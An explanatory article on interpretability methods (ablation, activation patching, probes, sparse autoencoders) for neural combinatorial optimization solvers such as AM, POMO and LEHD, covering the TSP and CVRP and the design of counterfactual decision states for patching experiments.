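# Ablation and activation patching in neural combinatorial optimization models

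## How a neural solver builds a route, and what an intervention changes

Neural combinatorial optimization (NCO) trains neural networks to find solutions to problems such as routing and scheduling, where there are far too many possibilities to check one by one. Many NCO models are constructive solvers, which build a delivery route one stop at a time, using a network to score every remaining stop at each step. Researchers use ablation and activation patching to find out what the numbers inside such a network do. Ablation removes some of those numbers while the network runs, and activation patching replaces them with numbers from another run. Researchers then check whether the scores or the route change.

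A neural solver's internal values are unlabeled, so researchers intervene on them to learn what they do. Training may produce values that track the distance between two stops, whether a stop lies on the convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make around all the stops), or which stop the route will reach three steps later. But a value can correlate with one of these properties without affecting the route. Telling whether the solver uses it requires knowing where each piece of information enters the network and where it can still affect the choice of the next stop.

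### Two problems and a policy

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP) there are $n$ nodes and a travel cost $c_{ij}$ between each pair. A solution is an ordering $\pi$ of the nodes that minimises the length of the closed tour:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} c_{\pi_t\,\pi_{t+1}}, \qquad \text{where } \pi_{n+1} \text{ stands for the first node, } \pi_1, \text{ again.}$$

In the usual benchmark, the nodes are random points in a unit square and the goal is to minimize total straight-line distance. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand $d_i$ for each customer and a vehicle capacity $Q$. Every route starts and ends at the depot, every customer gets exactly one visit, and the total demand on a route cannot exceed $Q$. With the standard settings for 100 customers (whole-number demands from 1 to 9, capacity 50), a full vehicle serves about ten customers.

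A constructive solver treats either problem as a chain of choices. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, write the probability of a whole tour for an instance $s$ as a product over steps:

$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_{1:t-1}).$$

The decision state consists of the instance and the partial solution. Kool and colleagues point out that much of this state is irrelevant for the TSP, including the order of the earlier visits, because the remaining problem is to find a path from the current node, through all the unvisited nodes, back to the first one.

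Before turning scores into probabilities, the program masks every forbidden node by setting its score to $-\infty$, which makes its probability exactly zero. In the TSP, the mask covers visited nodes. In the CVRP, it also covers customers whose demand exceeds the remaining capacity, and it stops the vehicle from choosing the depot twice in a row. Because the mask is separate from the learned representations, a researcher can badly damage a network's internals and still get a legal tour. A legal tour after an intervention is therefore not evidence that the network's own information about the constraints survived.

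A decoding rule then chooses a node based on the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable node at every step, so the same instance and starting point give the same rollout (the full sequence of decisions) each time. Sampling draws nodes at random in proportion to their probabilities. Greedy decoding is convenient for intervention work because any difference between the clean rollout and the altered one comes from the intervention rather than from random sampling.

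### One step in AM and POMO

The Attention Model (AM) of Kool and colleagues has two parts. The first, an encoder, runs once per instance. It projects each node's two coordinates linearly to a vector of 128 numbers, then passes the vectors through three attention layers, which update each node's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. It outputs one vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ per node and the mean of these vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, all of which stay fixed for the whole rollout.

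The decoder runs at every step and is much smaller. It begins by joining three vectors end to end into a context:

$$\mathbf{h}_{(c)} = [\,\bar{\mathbf{h}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\pi_{t-1}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\pi_1}\,],$$

that is, the mean of all nodes, the current node and the start node. (At the very first step, learned placeholders fill the last two slots.) One attention layer then updates this context. The context gives a query $\mathbf{q}$, each node gives a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$, and the new context is a weighted sum of the values, with larger weights where query and key match. Masked nodes get weight zero. A last comparison between the updated context and each node gives the score and the probability:

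$$u_j = 10 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key and the query is a fresh one, computed from the updated context. If three candidates score 4, 3 and 0, their probabilities come to about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

A candidate's vector is therefore the same at step 2 as at step 90. Anything that depends on the vehicle's current position must affect the scores through the context vector or the mask. Because the start node has already been visited, it can influence the scores only through its slot in the context and its small share of the mean. The $\tanh$ also limits every score to between −10 and 10 and flattens near those limits, so a large internal change to a candidate that already scores close to 10 may barely change its score.

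For the CVRP, Kool and colleagues add each customer's demand to its input features, and the context contains the mean node embedding, the current location and the remaining capacity. The context doesn't need to include the first node because every route ends at the depot.

*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses AM's network but changes how it is trained and how the first move is chosen. A closed tour can be written starting from any of its nodes, so instead of letting the network choose the first node, POMO runs one rollout from each node, or 100 rollouts for a 100-node instance. Training raises the probability of rollouts that beat their group's average, and at test time the program keeps the best rollout. The encoder has six layers, where Kool and colleagues used three, and the decoder's equations are otherwise unchanged.

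Keeping the best of 100 rollouts gives shorter tours but makes diagnosis harder, because damage to one rollout is hidden whenever a rollout from another start produces a shorter tour. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluate all their models on a single greedy rollout with no such extras.

### One step in LEHD

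AM and POMO have a heavy encoder and a light decoder. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) reverse this in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*. Their model, LEHD (light encoder, heavy decoder), has one attention layer in the encoder and six in the decoder. They reasoned that vectors computed once for all the nodes describe the relations among nodes less well as instances grow.

At step $t$ the decoder takes the encoder's vectors for the start node $x_1$, the current node $x_{t-1}$ and the set $H_a$ of available nodes, and leaves out everything else. It stacks them and passes the stack through all six layers:

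$$\widetilde{H}^{(0)} = \mathrm{Concat}(W_1\mathbf{h}_{x_1},\ W_2\mathbf{h}_{x_{t-1}},\ H_a), \qquad \widetilde{H}^{(l)} = \mathrm{AttentionLayer}(\widetilde{H}^{(l-1)}).$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ mark the first two rows as special. After the sixth layer, a single learned matrix turns each candidate's final vector into its score by a linear projection, and a softmax (the same exponential formula as in AM) turns scores into probabilities:

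$$u_i = W_O\,\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}_i^{(6)}, \qquad \mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{u}).$$

The start and current nodes get a score of $-\infty$. The model applies no $\tanh$, so scores have no upper limit. In the CVRP version, $W_O$ gives each customer two scores, one for driving there directly and one for going via the depot. The model receives the remaining capacity through the vectors of the start and current nodes.

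Papers use "start node" to mean different things. Luo and colleagues call the current node the "starting node" and the tour's first node the "destination", which makes sense if one thinks of the path still to be built. Askari and colleagues use "start node" for the tour's first node, which is less confusing. The LEHD paper's text pairs $W_1$ with the current node and $W_2$ with the first, but its equation reverses them, so anyone intervening on one of the two projections needs to check the code.

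LEHD's decoder, unlike those of AM and POMO, computes a new vector for each candidate at every step. This vector can carry information about the candidate as seen from the current position, which AM's fixed vectors cannot. A change to a decoder vector therefore lasts only one step unless the researcher reapplies it at the next, whereas an overwritten encoder vector affects every later decision that uses it.

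### Why these three

Interpretability work on routing has concentrated on AM, POMO and LEHD. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined the representations of all three. Askari and colleagues intervened on the same three models, in what they believe is the first causal study of such solvers.

They are not the newest models. As a reference point, Askari and colleagues also tested L2C-Insert, a 2025 solver that can insert a node anywhere in the partial tour instead of appending it at the end. They measured the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour exceeds the best known one, for greedy rollouts of models trained on 100 uniformly scattered nodes:

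| Solver | Gap at 100 nodes | Gap at 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| AM | 4.35% | 34.82% |
| POMO | 0.85% | 51.84% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 3.21% |
| L2C-Insert | 0.46% | 4.51% |

LEHD thus performs comparably to a solver published two years later and needs much less computation, while AM and POMO perform poorly on instances ten times larger than those in training. A comparison with one newer solver doesn't show how the three rank in the whole field. POMO is still used as a training method. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) uses its parallel rollouts and shared average to train a solver for a different routing problem.

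The differences between LEHD and the other two models may come from training as well as from the decoder. AM and POMO learned by reinforcement, from tour lengths, while LEHD learned by imitating near-optimal tours. Luo and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by training POMO on optimal tours as well. It still did badly on large instances, and they concluded that the heavy decoder is responsible for the difference. But they also trained LEHD on 50-node instances, once by reinforcement and once by imitation, with equal computing budgets. The gap at 1,000 nodes was 46.4% for reinforcement and 6.6% for imitation. The reinforcement run had not converged, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that the heavy decoder needs the right training to be useful. Any differences between the internals of these models may also be partly due to training.

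### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a problem feature from a network's frozen vectors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used LEHD's last decoder layer to predict the distance between the current node and a candidate with high accuracy. If the prediction succeeds on fresh data, the feature is decodable, meaning that a linear readout can recover it from the vectors, although the network itself may not use it.

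A toy version of LEHD's last step shows how a property can be decodable from the candidates' final vectors without affecting the solver's choice. Let each vector have two entries. The first measures how good the candidate is as a next stop, and the second is 1 for nodes on the convex hull and 0 for all others. Let $W_O = (1, 0)$. Candidate A has the vector (3, 1) and candidate B has (2, 0), so A scores 3, B scores 2, and the solver goes to A. A probe trained on these vectors predicts hull membership perfectly, but changing A's second entry to 0 or 50 leaves its score at 3. If A's first entry is set to 0 instead, the solver goes to B.

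The real LEHD can also hold information that doesn't affect its scores. For the TSP, $W_O$ amounts to a list of 128 weights, so a candidate's final vector can move in any of 127 independent directions without changing its score. Anything a probe reads along those directions in the last layer doesn't affect the score at that point. An earlier layer may still have used the same information to compute the part of the vector that does affect the score, so a finding that information is unused applies only to the place in the network where it was tested.

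Visited nodes give a second example, this time from a real model. Halfway through a tour, the encoder's vectors for these nodes still exist, and a probe could be trained on them. But LEHD's decoder does not receive them, except those for the start and current nodes, so overwriting the others at that point does not affect the rest of the route.

Finding out whether a component matters therefore takes an intervention. Let $z(s)$ be the scores that the model computes in decision state $s$, and let $a_c(s)$ be the activation of some component $c$: a single dimension, an attention head, a node's whole vector. An intervention runs the model on $s$ with that one activation set to a chosen value $v$,

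$$z(s \mid a_c \leftarrow v),$$

and compares the result with $z(s)$. Whatever the network computes before $c$ stays as it was, and everything that depends on $c$ comes out afresh. The three kinds of intervention differ only in $v$:

- In ablation, $v$ is an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average over many instances. The question is how much the decision depends on what the component held.
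- In activation patching, $v = a_c(s')$, the value the same component takes in another input or state $s'$, the donor. Some experiments take it from another node instead. The scores should move in the way the difference between original and donor predicts.
- In steering, $v = a_c(s) + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is a direction that supposedly stands for a feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

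The solver papers also use "ablation" in a second machine learning sense, which is training separate models with and without a component. Luo and colleagues did this in their ablation study of normalisation. Such a study shows what the component contributes to learning, whereas removing it from a finished model at run time shows what that model relies on.

Researchers disagree about which method explains more. Zhang and colleagues rate probing above neuron ablation and gradient-based attribution. They argue that attribution measures how sensitive the output is but does not show whether, or where, the network encodes a piece of knowledge. Askari and colleagues object that probing cannot determine whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Both objections seem right, and the first also applies to ablation, since a large effect from ablating a vector does not show what information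 the vector held.

### Where patching comes from

Patching follows the logic of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The split depends on what the outcome would have been if the cause had stayed the same but the intermediate variable had taken the value it has under a different cause. Researchers can't arrange this directly in a study of people, so they have to rely on assumptions, but they can do it in a neural network with a few lines of code.

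Language-model research made the technique popular. Askari and colleagues cite two papers from 2022, among other works. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored single internal states from the run without noise to see which ones recovered the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They substituted activations from sentences with other names to trace which attention heads in GPT-2 small perform this task.

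In a language model, the "other input" for activation patching can be the same sentence with one name swapped. The choice is much less obvious for a routing solver, because its input is a set of points that shrinks as the tour grows, and changing one coordinate alters many distances at once.

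## Finding candidate features: behaviour, probes and sparse autoencoders

To be testable by intervention, a claim must name a component, a problem feature and a change in the solver's decisions. "Does LEHD take distance into account?" is too vague because it leaves open which part of the network to change and what result would count as a no. A testable claim might be that dimension 31 of a candidate's vector after LEHD's last decoder layer carries the candidate's distance from the current node, so giving a distant candidate the value of a nearby one should raise its score relative to the others. The claim fails if the score doesn't move, or if a value taken from an equally distant candidate raises it just as much.

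Each LEHD vector has 128 dimensions, and a dimension's number doesn't show what it represents. To arrive at a claim such as "dimension 31 represents distance", researchers look for patterns in the routes a solver builds and then for traces of problem features in its vectors.

### Patterns in finished tours

Askari and colleagues measured how a tour turns around its start node. They took the first edge as a reference direction, $\mathbf{a} = x_{\pi_2} - x_{\pi_1}$, and at each later step computed the signed angle between it and the line from the start node to the current node, $\mathbf{v}_t = x_{\pi_t} - x_{\pi_1}$:

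$$\theta_t = \operatorname{atan2}\left(a^x v_t^y - a^y v_t^x,\ \mathbf{a}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{v}_t\right).$$

They let the angle run past 180° instead of jumping to −180°, and averaged it over many instances. A falling average means that tours tend to run clockwise. POMO's tours run clockwise, AM's run anti-clockwise, and those of LEHD and L2C-Insert have no preferred direction. An individual LEHD tour may still circle the square, but the two directions cancel out in the average. A tour has the same length in both directions, so the preference looks like an arbitrary convention learned in training. In the CVRP, POMO's routes still run clockwise, while AM's now tend mildly clockwise.

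The second measurement is how often a tour moves inward from the outermost nodes and back. Removing the convex hull from a set of points leaves a smaller set with its own hull, and repeating this divides the points into nested layers, which give each node a depth. Askari and colleagues scaled the depths of the visited nodes to between 0 and 1 and sorted them into equal bins. They counted an oscillation whenever a tour left the outermost bin, passed the halfway depth and came back. With four bins, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 counts as one oscillation and 1, 2, 1 as none. Tours from AM and POMO oscillate more often than those from LEHD and L2C-Insert, and the difference grows with the number of nodes.

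CVRP routes are too short for this count to be useful, so Askari and colleagues split each route at its farthest point from the depot. They counted steps towards the depot in the first part, and steps away from it in the second, as reversals. POMO's routes had more reversals than LEHD's.

Rotating an instance doesn't change which tour is best, but it does change how well these solvers do. Askari and colleagues tried six orientations of each uniform 100-node instance and measured the difference between the largest and smallest optimality gaps. This difference averaged 1.03 percentage points for LEHD, 1.71 for POMO and 4.84 for AM. On clustered instances, the averages were 2.39, 11.61 and 79.98. AM in particular seems to depend on the points' absolute positions. Some of the effect may come from unfamiliar coordinates, though, since rotating the square by 60° can move points outside the region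 the model saw in training.

An optimal tour always visits the hull's corners in their order around the hull, but keeping this order is weak evidence that a solver represents the hull. On uniform 500-node instances, AM broke the order less often than LEHD (on about 1% of instances, compared with about 15%), even though AM's gap was much larger (20.95%, compared with 1.62%). A steady sweep around the square would keep the order without the network representing hull membership.

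Askari and colleagues attribute the sweep to training on uniformly scattered points. To test this they retrained the models on clustered instances. POMO's oscillations then took place largely inside single clusters, where it oscillated more than the original POMO did, and the preferred directions of AM and POMO survived. The optimality gaps changed as follows:

| Solver and training data | Clustered, 100 nodes | Uniform, 100 nodes | Clustered, 1,000 nodes | Uniform, 1,000 nodes |
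|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, uniform | 7.00% | 0.85% | 66.42% | 51.84% |
| POMO, clustered | 2.61% | 3.18% | 37.36% | 36.95% |
| LEHD, uniform | 1.49% | 0.57% | 9.58% | 3.21% |
| LEHD, clustered | 0.45% | 0.85% | 2.76% | 1.76% |

Training on clustered instances improves both solvers on large instances, even uniform ones, but makes them somewhat worse on the uniform 100-node instances that the original models were trained on. Askari and colleagues suggest that the retrained models solve each cluster as a small problem and then connect the clusters, but they call this a behavioural hypothesis.

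Retraining shows that the data shape the strategy, but not which activations encode it. A network could produce a clockwise tour by representing the bearing of the start node, or by preferring candidates a little further clockwise around the centre of the square, which needs only coordinates. Distinguishing between these requires examining the network's activations.

### What probes recover

Zhang and colleagues designed four probing tasks, two for the TSP and two for the CVRP. In each task, a linear model predicts a property of a pair of nodes from their vectors, $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$. For quantities, they report $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains on new data (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). For yes-or-no labels, they report the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5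 is chance).

The first task is to predict the distance between the current node and a candidate. The second, called avoidance of myopia, is to distinguish two choices from the same position: the next node in the optimal tour (label 1) and the nearest node, which a greedy rule picks instead (label 0). To verify the labels, each instance was re-solved with the greedy edge forced in and again with the optimal edge forbidden, to confirm that the tour got longer both times.

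They ran every probe with and without interaction terms, the elementwise product $\mathbf{h}_i \odot \mathbf{h}_j$. These are the results for the final node vectors on 100-node instances, with AM's initial embeddings (the coordinates after the first linear projection, before any attention) as the baseline:

| Vectors | Distance, $R^2$ | Distance with products, $R^2$ | Myopia, AUC | Myopia with products, AUC |
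|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial embeddings | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AM | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The 0.71 in the first row comes from a network that has computed nothing yet. Squared distance expands to

$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = \|x_i\|^2 + \|x_j\|^2 - 2\,x_i^{\mathsf T}x_j,$$

and a linear probe on the two vectors side by side can't form the last term, which multiplies one node's coordinates by the other's. The interaction terms supply it. So AM's 0.97 is an improvement on 0.71, not on zero, and some of the calculation takes place in the probe. That doesn't make the result meaningless, because AM's decoder also multiplies queries by keys and could do something similar.

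Probes on LEHD don't need product terms, because the decoder has already combined each candidate's vector with the current node's. Zhang and colleagues checked this with two further probes on 20-node instances. The first predicted the distance between two candidates other than the current node and reached an $R^2$ of only 0.09. The second used the current node's vector from before the decoder's attention and reached 0.26, compared with 0.94 after all six layers. LEHD's final vectors therefore contain distances from the current node rather than a general map of the instance, which makes them a poor choice of component for an intervention on the distance between two arbitrary candidates.

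In LEHD, the $R^2$ for distance is above 0.99 in the first decoder layer and slightly lower in the last. Between the same layers, the AUC for myopia without products rises from 0.72 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that early layers represent space and later ones represent strategy.

The probe may succeed at the myopia task even if the vectors encode no foresight. If the greedy and optimal tours agree up to the step in question, both choices are still unvisited, and the greedy one is nearer by construction. The probe could then separate the classes perfectly using a vector that recorded only whether a candidate is the nearest unvisited node. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on distance alone, and they report its AUC as close to 0.5 in the main text but 0.64 in the appendix. Neither figure rules out this simpler explanation, because a candidate's raw distance doesn't show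 whether another candidate is nearer. Adding negative examples that are neither nearest nor optimal would rule it out.

For the CVRP, Zhang and colleagues probed for the sum of two customers' demands and for whether two customers share a route in a near-optimal solution. Demand is an input, so a probe on the initial embeddings already scores a perfect 1, and the demand probe can only show how much of that information later embeddings retain. On 100-customer instances, probes on the final embeddings scored 0.96 for AM, 0.87 for POMO and 0.94 for LEHD. When the probe received only the product of the two customers' embeddings, the scores fell to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.83. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some solvers may therefore be unable to judge capacity and rely on the mask. The hypothesis is reasonable, but these results support it only weakly, because the decoder applies learned matrices before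 it multiplies vectors together and receives the remaining capacity as a separate input.

Shared routes are more interesting because the initial embeddings barely predict them (AUC 0.50, or 0.58 with products). With products, the AUC rose to 0.93 for AM, 0.80 for POMO and 0.86 for LEHD. Zhang and colleagues point out that AM has the most decodable routes of the three but isn't the best CVRP solver.

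### How much does training add?

Comparing a probe's results with a baseline on the initial embeddings shows what the attention layers add, but not how much of that is due to training. Attention layers with random weights also mix and transform coordinates, and a probe may find a feature in the result. Zhang and colleagues report that LEHD's myopia score is at its peak from the start of training, which they interpret as early learning. Measuring the score on an untrained LEHD would show whether much of it comes from the architecture alone.

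Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, included this control. They trained AM-style solvers on 100-node instances and asked whether the encoder's vectors reveal two things that the solver never had to output. One is which node, if removed, would shorten the optimal tour most:

$$\Delta_i = L^*(X) - L^*(X \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $L^*(X)$ is the length of the optimal tour through the nodes $X$. The other is which edge of the optimal tour would cost most if it became unavailable. Getting the true answers takes 101 exact solves per instance, so they labelled 3,000 instances for the first task and 1,000 for the second. Besides linear probes they used a Set Transformer, an attention network that compares all the candidates with one another. The table gives the share of test instances on which each method ranked the right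 candidate first:

| Method | Node to remove | Edge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, untrained encoder | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Linear probe, trained encoder | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| Set Transformer, untrained encoder | 50.3% | 22.0% |
| Set Transformer, geometry only | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Set Transformer, trained encoder | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Simple geometric rule | 44.0% | 54.0% |

The simple rule is the distance to the nearest neighbour for nodes and the shortest detour through one other node for edges.

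On node removal, the Set Transformer reaches most of its accuracy from plain geometry, without a trained solver. Using the trained encoder adds less than four percentage points on 250 test instances, where sampling error alone is about three. Training makes a much clearer difference for the linear probes, which can do little calculation of their own, and on the edge task, although a one-line detour formula still beats every probe on that task. Combining the probe with stronger methods helped. For edges, adding it to a repair heuristic that already has the optimal tour raised accuracy from 67% to 73%, a gain of six instances out of 100.

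Narad and colleagues also probed checkpoints throughout training and found that probes were generally more accurate on checkpoints that were better solvers. Across all three model sizes, the rank correlation between solver quality and the linear probe's accuracy was 0.90 for nodes and 0.69 for edges, although it was −0.45 for the smallest model on the edge task. Training on tours therefore puts information about removal sensitivity into the encoder in a form that a linear probe can extract, but these experiments don't test whether the decoder uses it.

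### From a probe to single dimensions

A probe's accuracy can show that a vector encodes a feature, but not where in the vector. To find where, Zhang and colleagues examined the probe's coefficients, a method they call coefficient significance probing. A probe on two 128-number vectors has 256 coefficients. They fitted the probe as an ordinary statistical regression, which gives each coefficient a size and a significance level, and corrected for testing all 256 at once by limiting the expected share of false positives to 5%.

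In LEHD, the largest coefficients belonged to the candidate's vector. Dimensions 31 and 69 ranked first and second for distance, and dimensions 31 and 97 did for myopia. The order stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues ran a model trained on 20 nodes with 100 nodes. In AM and POMO, the leading dimensions mostly changed between those sizes, though they overlapped between 20 and 21 nodes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that solvers generalise when they keep a feature in the same few dimensions.

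Their CVRP results fit this less well. In AM, dimension 61 ranked first for demand at both sizes, perhaps because demand is a raw input. In LEHD, none of the top five dimensions for shared routes at 20 customers were in the top five at 100.

A large coefficient is a reason to test a dimension, but it has several possible causes. Its size depends on the dimension's scale. A dimension with values in the tens, as some of LEHD's have, needs a smaller coefficient to contribute the same amount as one that varies by tenths. The coefficient also depends on the other 255 inputs, because the probe can split weight between correlated dimensions or put most of it on one. The probe was also trained on labels such as the optimal next node, not on the solver's own scores.

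Dimension 31 is hard to label because it ranks first for both distance and myopia. On 20-node instances, its coefficient is positive in both tasks, while that of dimension 97 is negative in both. We would expect this pattern if the myopia probe were partly detecting that the optimal node is farther away than the greedy one. Zhang and colleagues plotted nodes by their values on 31 and 97 and showed three instances in which the current node was closer, in that plot, to the optimal next node than to the spatially nearest one. These examples are suggestive, but they don't establish whether the dimensions encode a node's distance from the current node or its quality as the next stop. Zeroing both dimensions made the tours much worse, but this result is also consistent with either interpretation.

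### Features without labels

Probes only find what researchers think to ask about. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It's a second network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, in the hope that each entry will stand for one thing even where a single dimension responds to several. For a node's vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

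$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero and training makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to an AM-style solver that they had trained with reinforcement learning on uniform 100-node instances. They ran the solver on 100,000 instances and trained the autoencoder on the output of the last encoder layer. They tried 24 combinations of dictionary size, sparsity and penalty strength, and chose a dictionary four times as large as the encoder's output vector, with a tenth of its entries active at once and a penalty of 0.001. For a vector of 128 numbers, that would mean 512 features,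 about 51 of them active for any node. Reconstruction was nearly perfect. They chose the settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, and they acknowledge that this choice needs a more systematic evaluation.

To interpret a feature, Narad and colleagues plotted the nodes of ten instances together and coloured each node by how strongly the feature responded to it. Some features responded strongly to nodes on the convex hull, some to nodes in dense clusters, and some to nodes on one side of a straight or curved line through the plot. The researchers call these boundary, cluster and separator features, respectively.

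These names come from looking at plots, which is risky, as the boundary features show. When 100 points are scattered over a square, nearly all the hull nodes lie close to the square's edges, so a feature that responds to extreme coordinates would look almost the same in a plot as one that responds to hull membership. Overlaying ten instances in fixed coordinates makes position especially prominent. Distinguishing the two kinds of feature requires instances in which nodes close to the square's edges are not on the hull.

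Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as "primarily correlational" and say it doesn't establish that any feature causes the solver to choose a particular node. They also warn that the dictionary may reflect the training data or the autoencoder's objective, and propose patching, steering and ablation as the next step. Their dictionary makes such tests possible because each feature corresponds to a direction in the encoder's vectors. For example, one can subtract the boundary feature's contribution before the decoder runs and see whether the scores of hull nodes change.

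### Rules from a surrogate

*Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (2026) offers hypotheses as readable programs. These programs make up a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the neural solver. Unlike a direction in a 128-dimensional space, a program can express a rule explicitly, and a researcher can check it against instances by hand.

Ablating the surrogate shows only which programs the surrogate needs to imitate the solver, because the solver's own weights and activations stay the same. Suppose one program favours nearby candidates and another favours hull nodes, and deleting the hull program makes the surrogate agree with the solver less often. The solver may still have been making those choices from coordinates alone. Ablating the surrogate can also miss a feature that the solver uses. If a third program overlaps with the hull program, deleting the hull program may change nothing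 in the surrogate even though the solver relies heavily on hull membership.

To test the hull rule on the solver itself, a researcher must find decision states where it and rival rules select different nodes, locate a network component that varies with hull membership in those states, and change that component while the original network runs.

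## Choosing the decision state, the counterfactual and the site of intervention

Activation patching compares two runs of the same network, and the comparison is informative only if the runs differ in the feature under test and in little else. Language-model researchers can arrange this fairly easily. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, pairs a clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different word, a different target letter or both. It then copies internal states from the clean run into the corrupted one, one layer and one text position at a time. The prompts otherwise match, so a position in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Texts of unequal length can still be aligned from the start. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language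 model's answers), cuts the donor run's activations to the target's length and copies them over the positions the two runs share.

Routing models have no such positions. Kool and colleagues left out positional encoding, the signal that marks word order in a language model, so reordering AM's input list doesn't change any node's vector. Node 7 in one random instance doesn't correspond to node 7 in another, and two states may contain different numbers of candidates. The encoder also mixes every node's vector with all the others, so moving one node out of 100 changes all 100 encoder vectors, even if only slightly.

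### Matching the decision state

Two states are easiest to compare when they have the same number of nodes, the same step, the same visited set and the same current node. For the CVRP, they should also have the same remaining capacity.

Instance size matters because it changes the scale of distances and demands. With ten times as many nodes in the same square, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about a third as large. In the CVRP, the standard capacity grows from 50 for 100 customers to 250 for 1,000. Luo and colleagues, like Kool and colleagues, divide demands by capacity before the network receives them, so a demand of 5 enters as 0.1 in the smaller instance and 0.02 in the larger one.

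If a researcher moves one node and reruns the solver, the solver may choose a different route long before the step of interest. The two runs then have different current nodes, candidates and masks at that step. Forcing both runs to repeat the original run's choices up to that step gives them the same visited set and current node. If the moved node is still unvisited, the route so far also has the same length in both runs.

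Forcing can put a solver in a state that it would not reach by itself. This matters less for LEHD because Luo and colleagues cut random stretches of at least four nodes out of optimal tours, in either direction, and trained the model to rebuild the path between the two ends. A LEHD state with 40 candidates left therefore resembles a fresh training problem with 42 nodes, and a researcher can set one up without any preceding route.

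Deleting the visited nodes before the encoder runs differs from visiting them. In a full run, visited nodes take part in the encoder's attention layer, so they affect the candidates' vectors even though the decoder never receives the visited nodes themselves. Moving a visited node other than the start or current node would therefore be a useful control for both AM and LEHD. The remaining problem stays the same, so any change in the scores shows how much a move disturbs the network when it should make no difference.

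LEHD's decoder adds the remaining capacity to the vectors of the start and current nodes, so copying the current node's vector from inside the decoder also copies the donor's capacity, whereas copying it from the encoder does not. Neither patch changes the mask. If the donor's vehicle has 30 units left and the recipient's has 4, the decoder patch produces scores that reflect the larger capacity, but the mask still excludes every customer with a demand above 4.

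The state should also be one in which at least two candidates have a substantial probability. Askari and colleagues found that in most states one candidate has a probability close to 1, so for an experiment in which they moved nodes, they used only states where the second choice had a probability above 0.20. This filter matters because a split of 0.8 to 0.2 between two candidates corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4, and a split of 0.999 to 0.001 to about 6.9. An intervention that reduces the difference by 2 would reverse the first decision but not the second. With this filter, however, the results describe only close decisions, which are a minority.

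### Four kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual supplies the altered activation. Researchers can get one by editing the instance, rotating or reflecting it, using a different instance, or taking another node's vector from the same run.

| Counterfactual | What it holds fixed | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Move one node or change one demand | Size, step, forced route, all other inputs | All distances from the moved node, perhaps the hull, and every encoder vector; for a demand, perhaps the mask |
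| Rotate or reflect the instance | All distances, the hull, the optimal tour | All coordinates; a reflection also reverses clockwise and anti-clockwise |
| Donor from another instance | Size, step and the node's role, if matched | The whole layout |
| Donor node in the same instance | Layout, route so far, candidates, mask | Every property of the replaced node at once |

Moving one node is the closest equivalent to changing one word, and it allows the most control. Suppose we want to test whether a component represents a candidate's distance from the current node. Moving the candidate directly toward or away from the current node changes only its distance from that node, while moving it along a circle centered on the current node changes only its direction. Both moves also change its distances from the other nodes, so neither isolates the feature completely, but a component that responds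 only to the first move is much more likely to represent distance than one that responds to both.

An even smaller edit can change whether a node is on the hull. Suppose three consecutive corners of the hull lie at (0.2, 0.05), (0.5, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.05), and every other node lies higher. Raising the middle node to (0.5, 0.06), a move of only 2% of the square's side, takes it off the hull. As a control, the node can be shifted sideways by the same amount, which leaves it on the hull. Comparing the two edits also separates hull membership from closeness to the square's edge.
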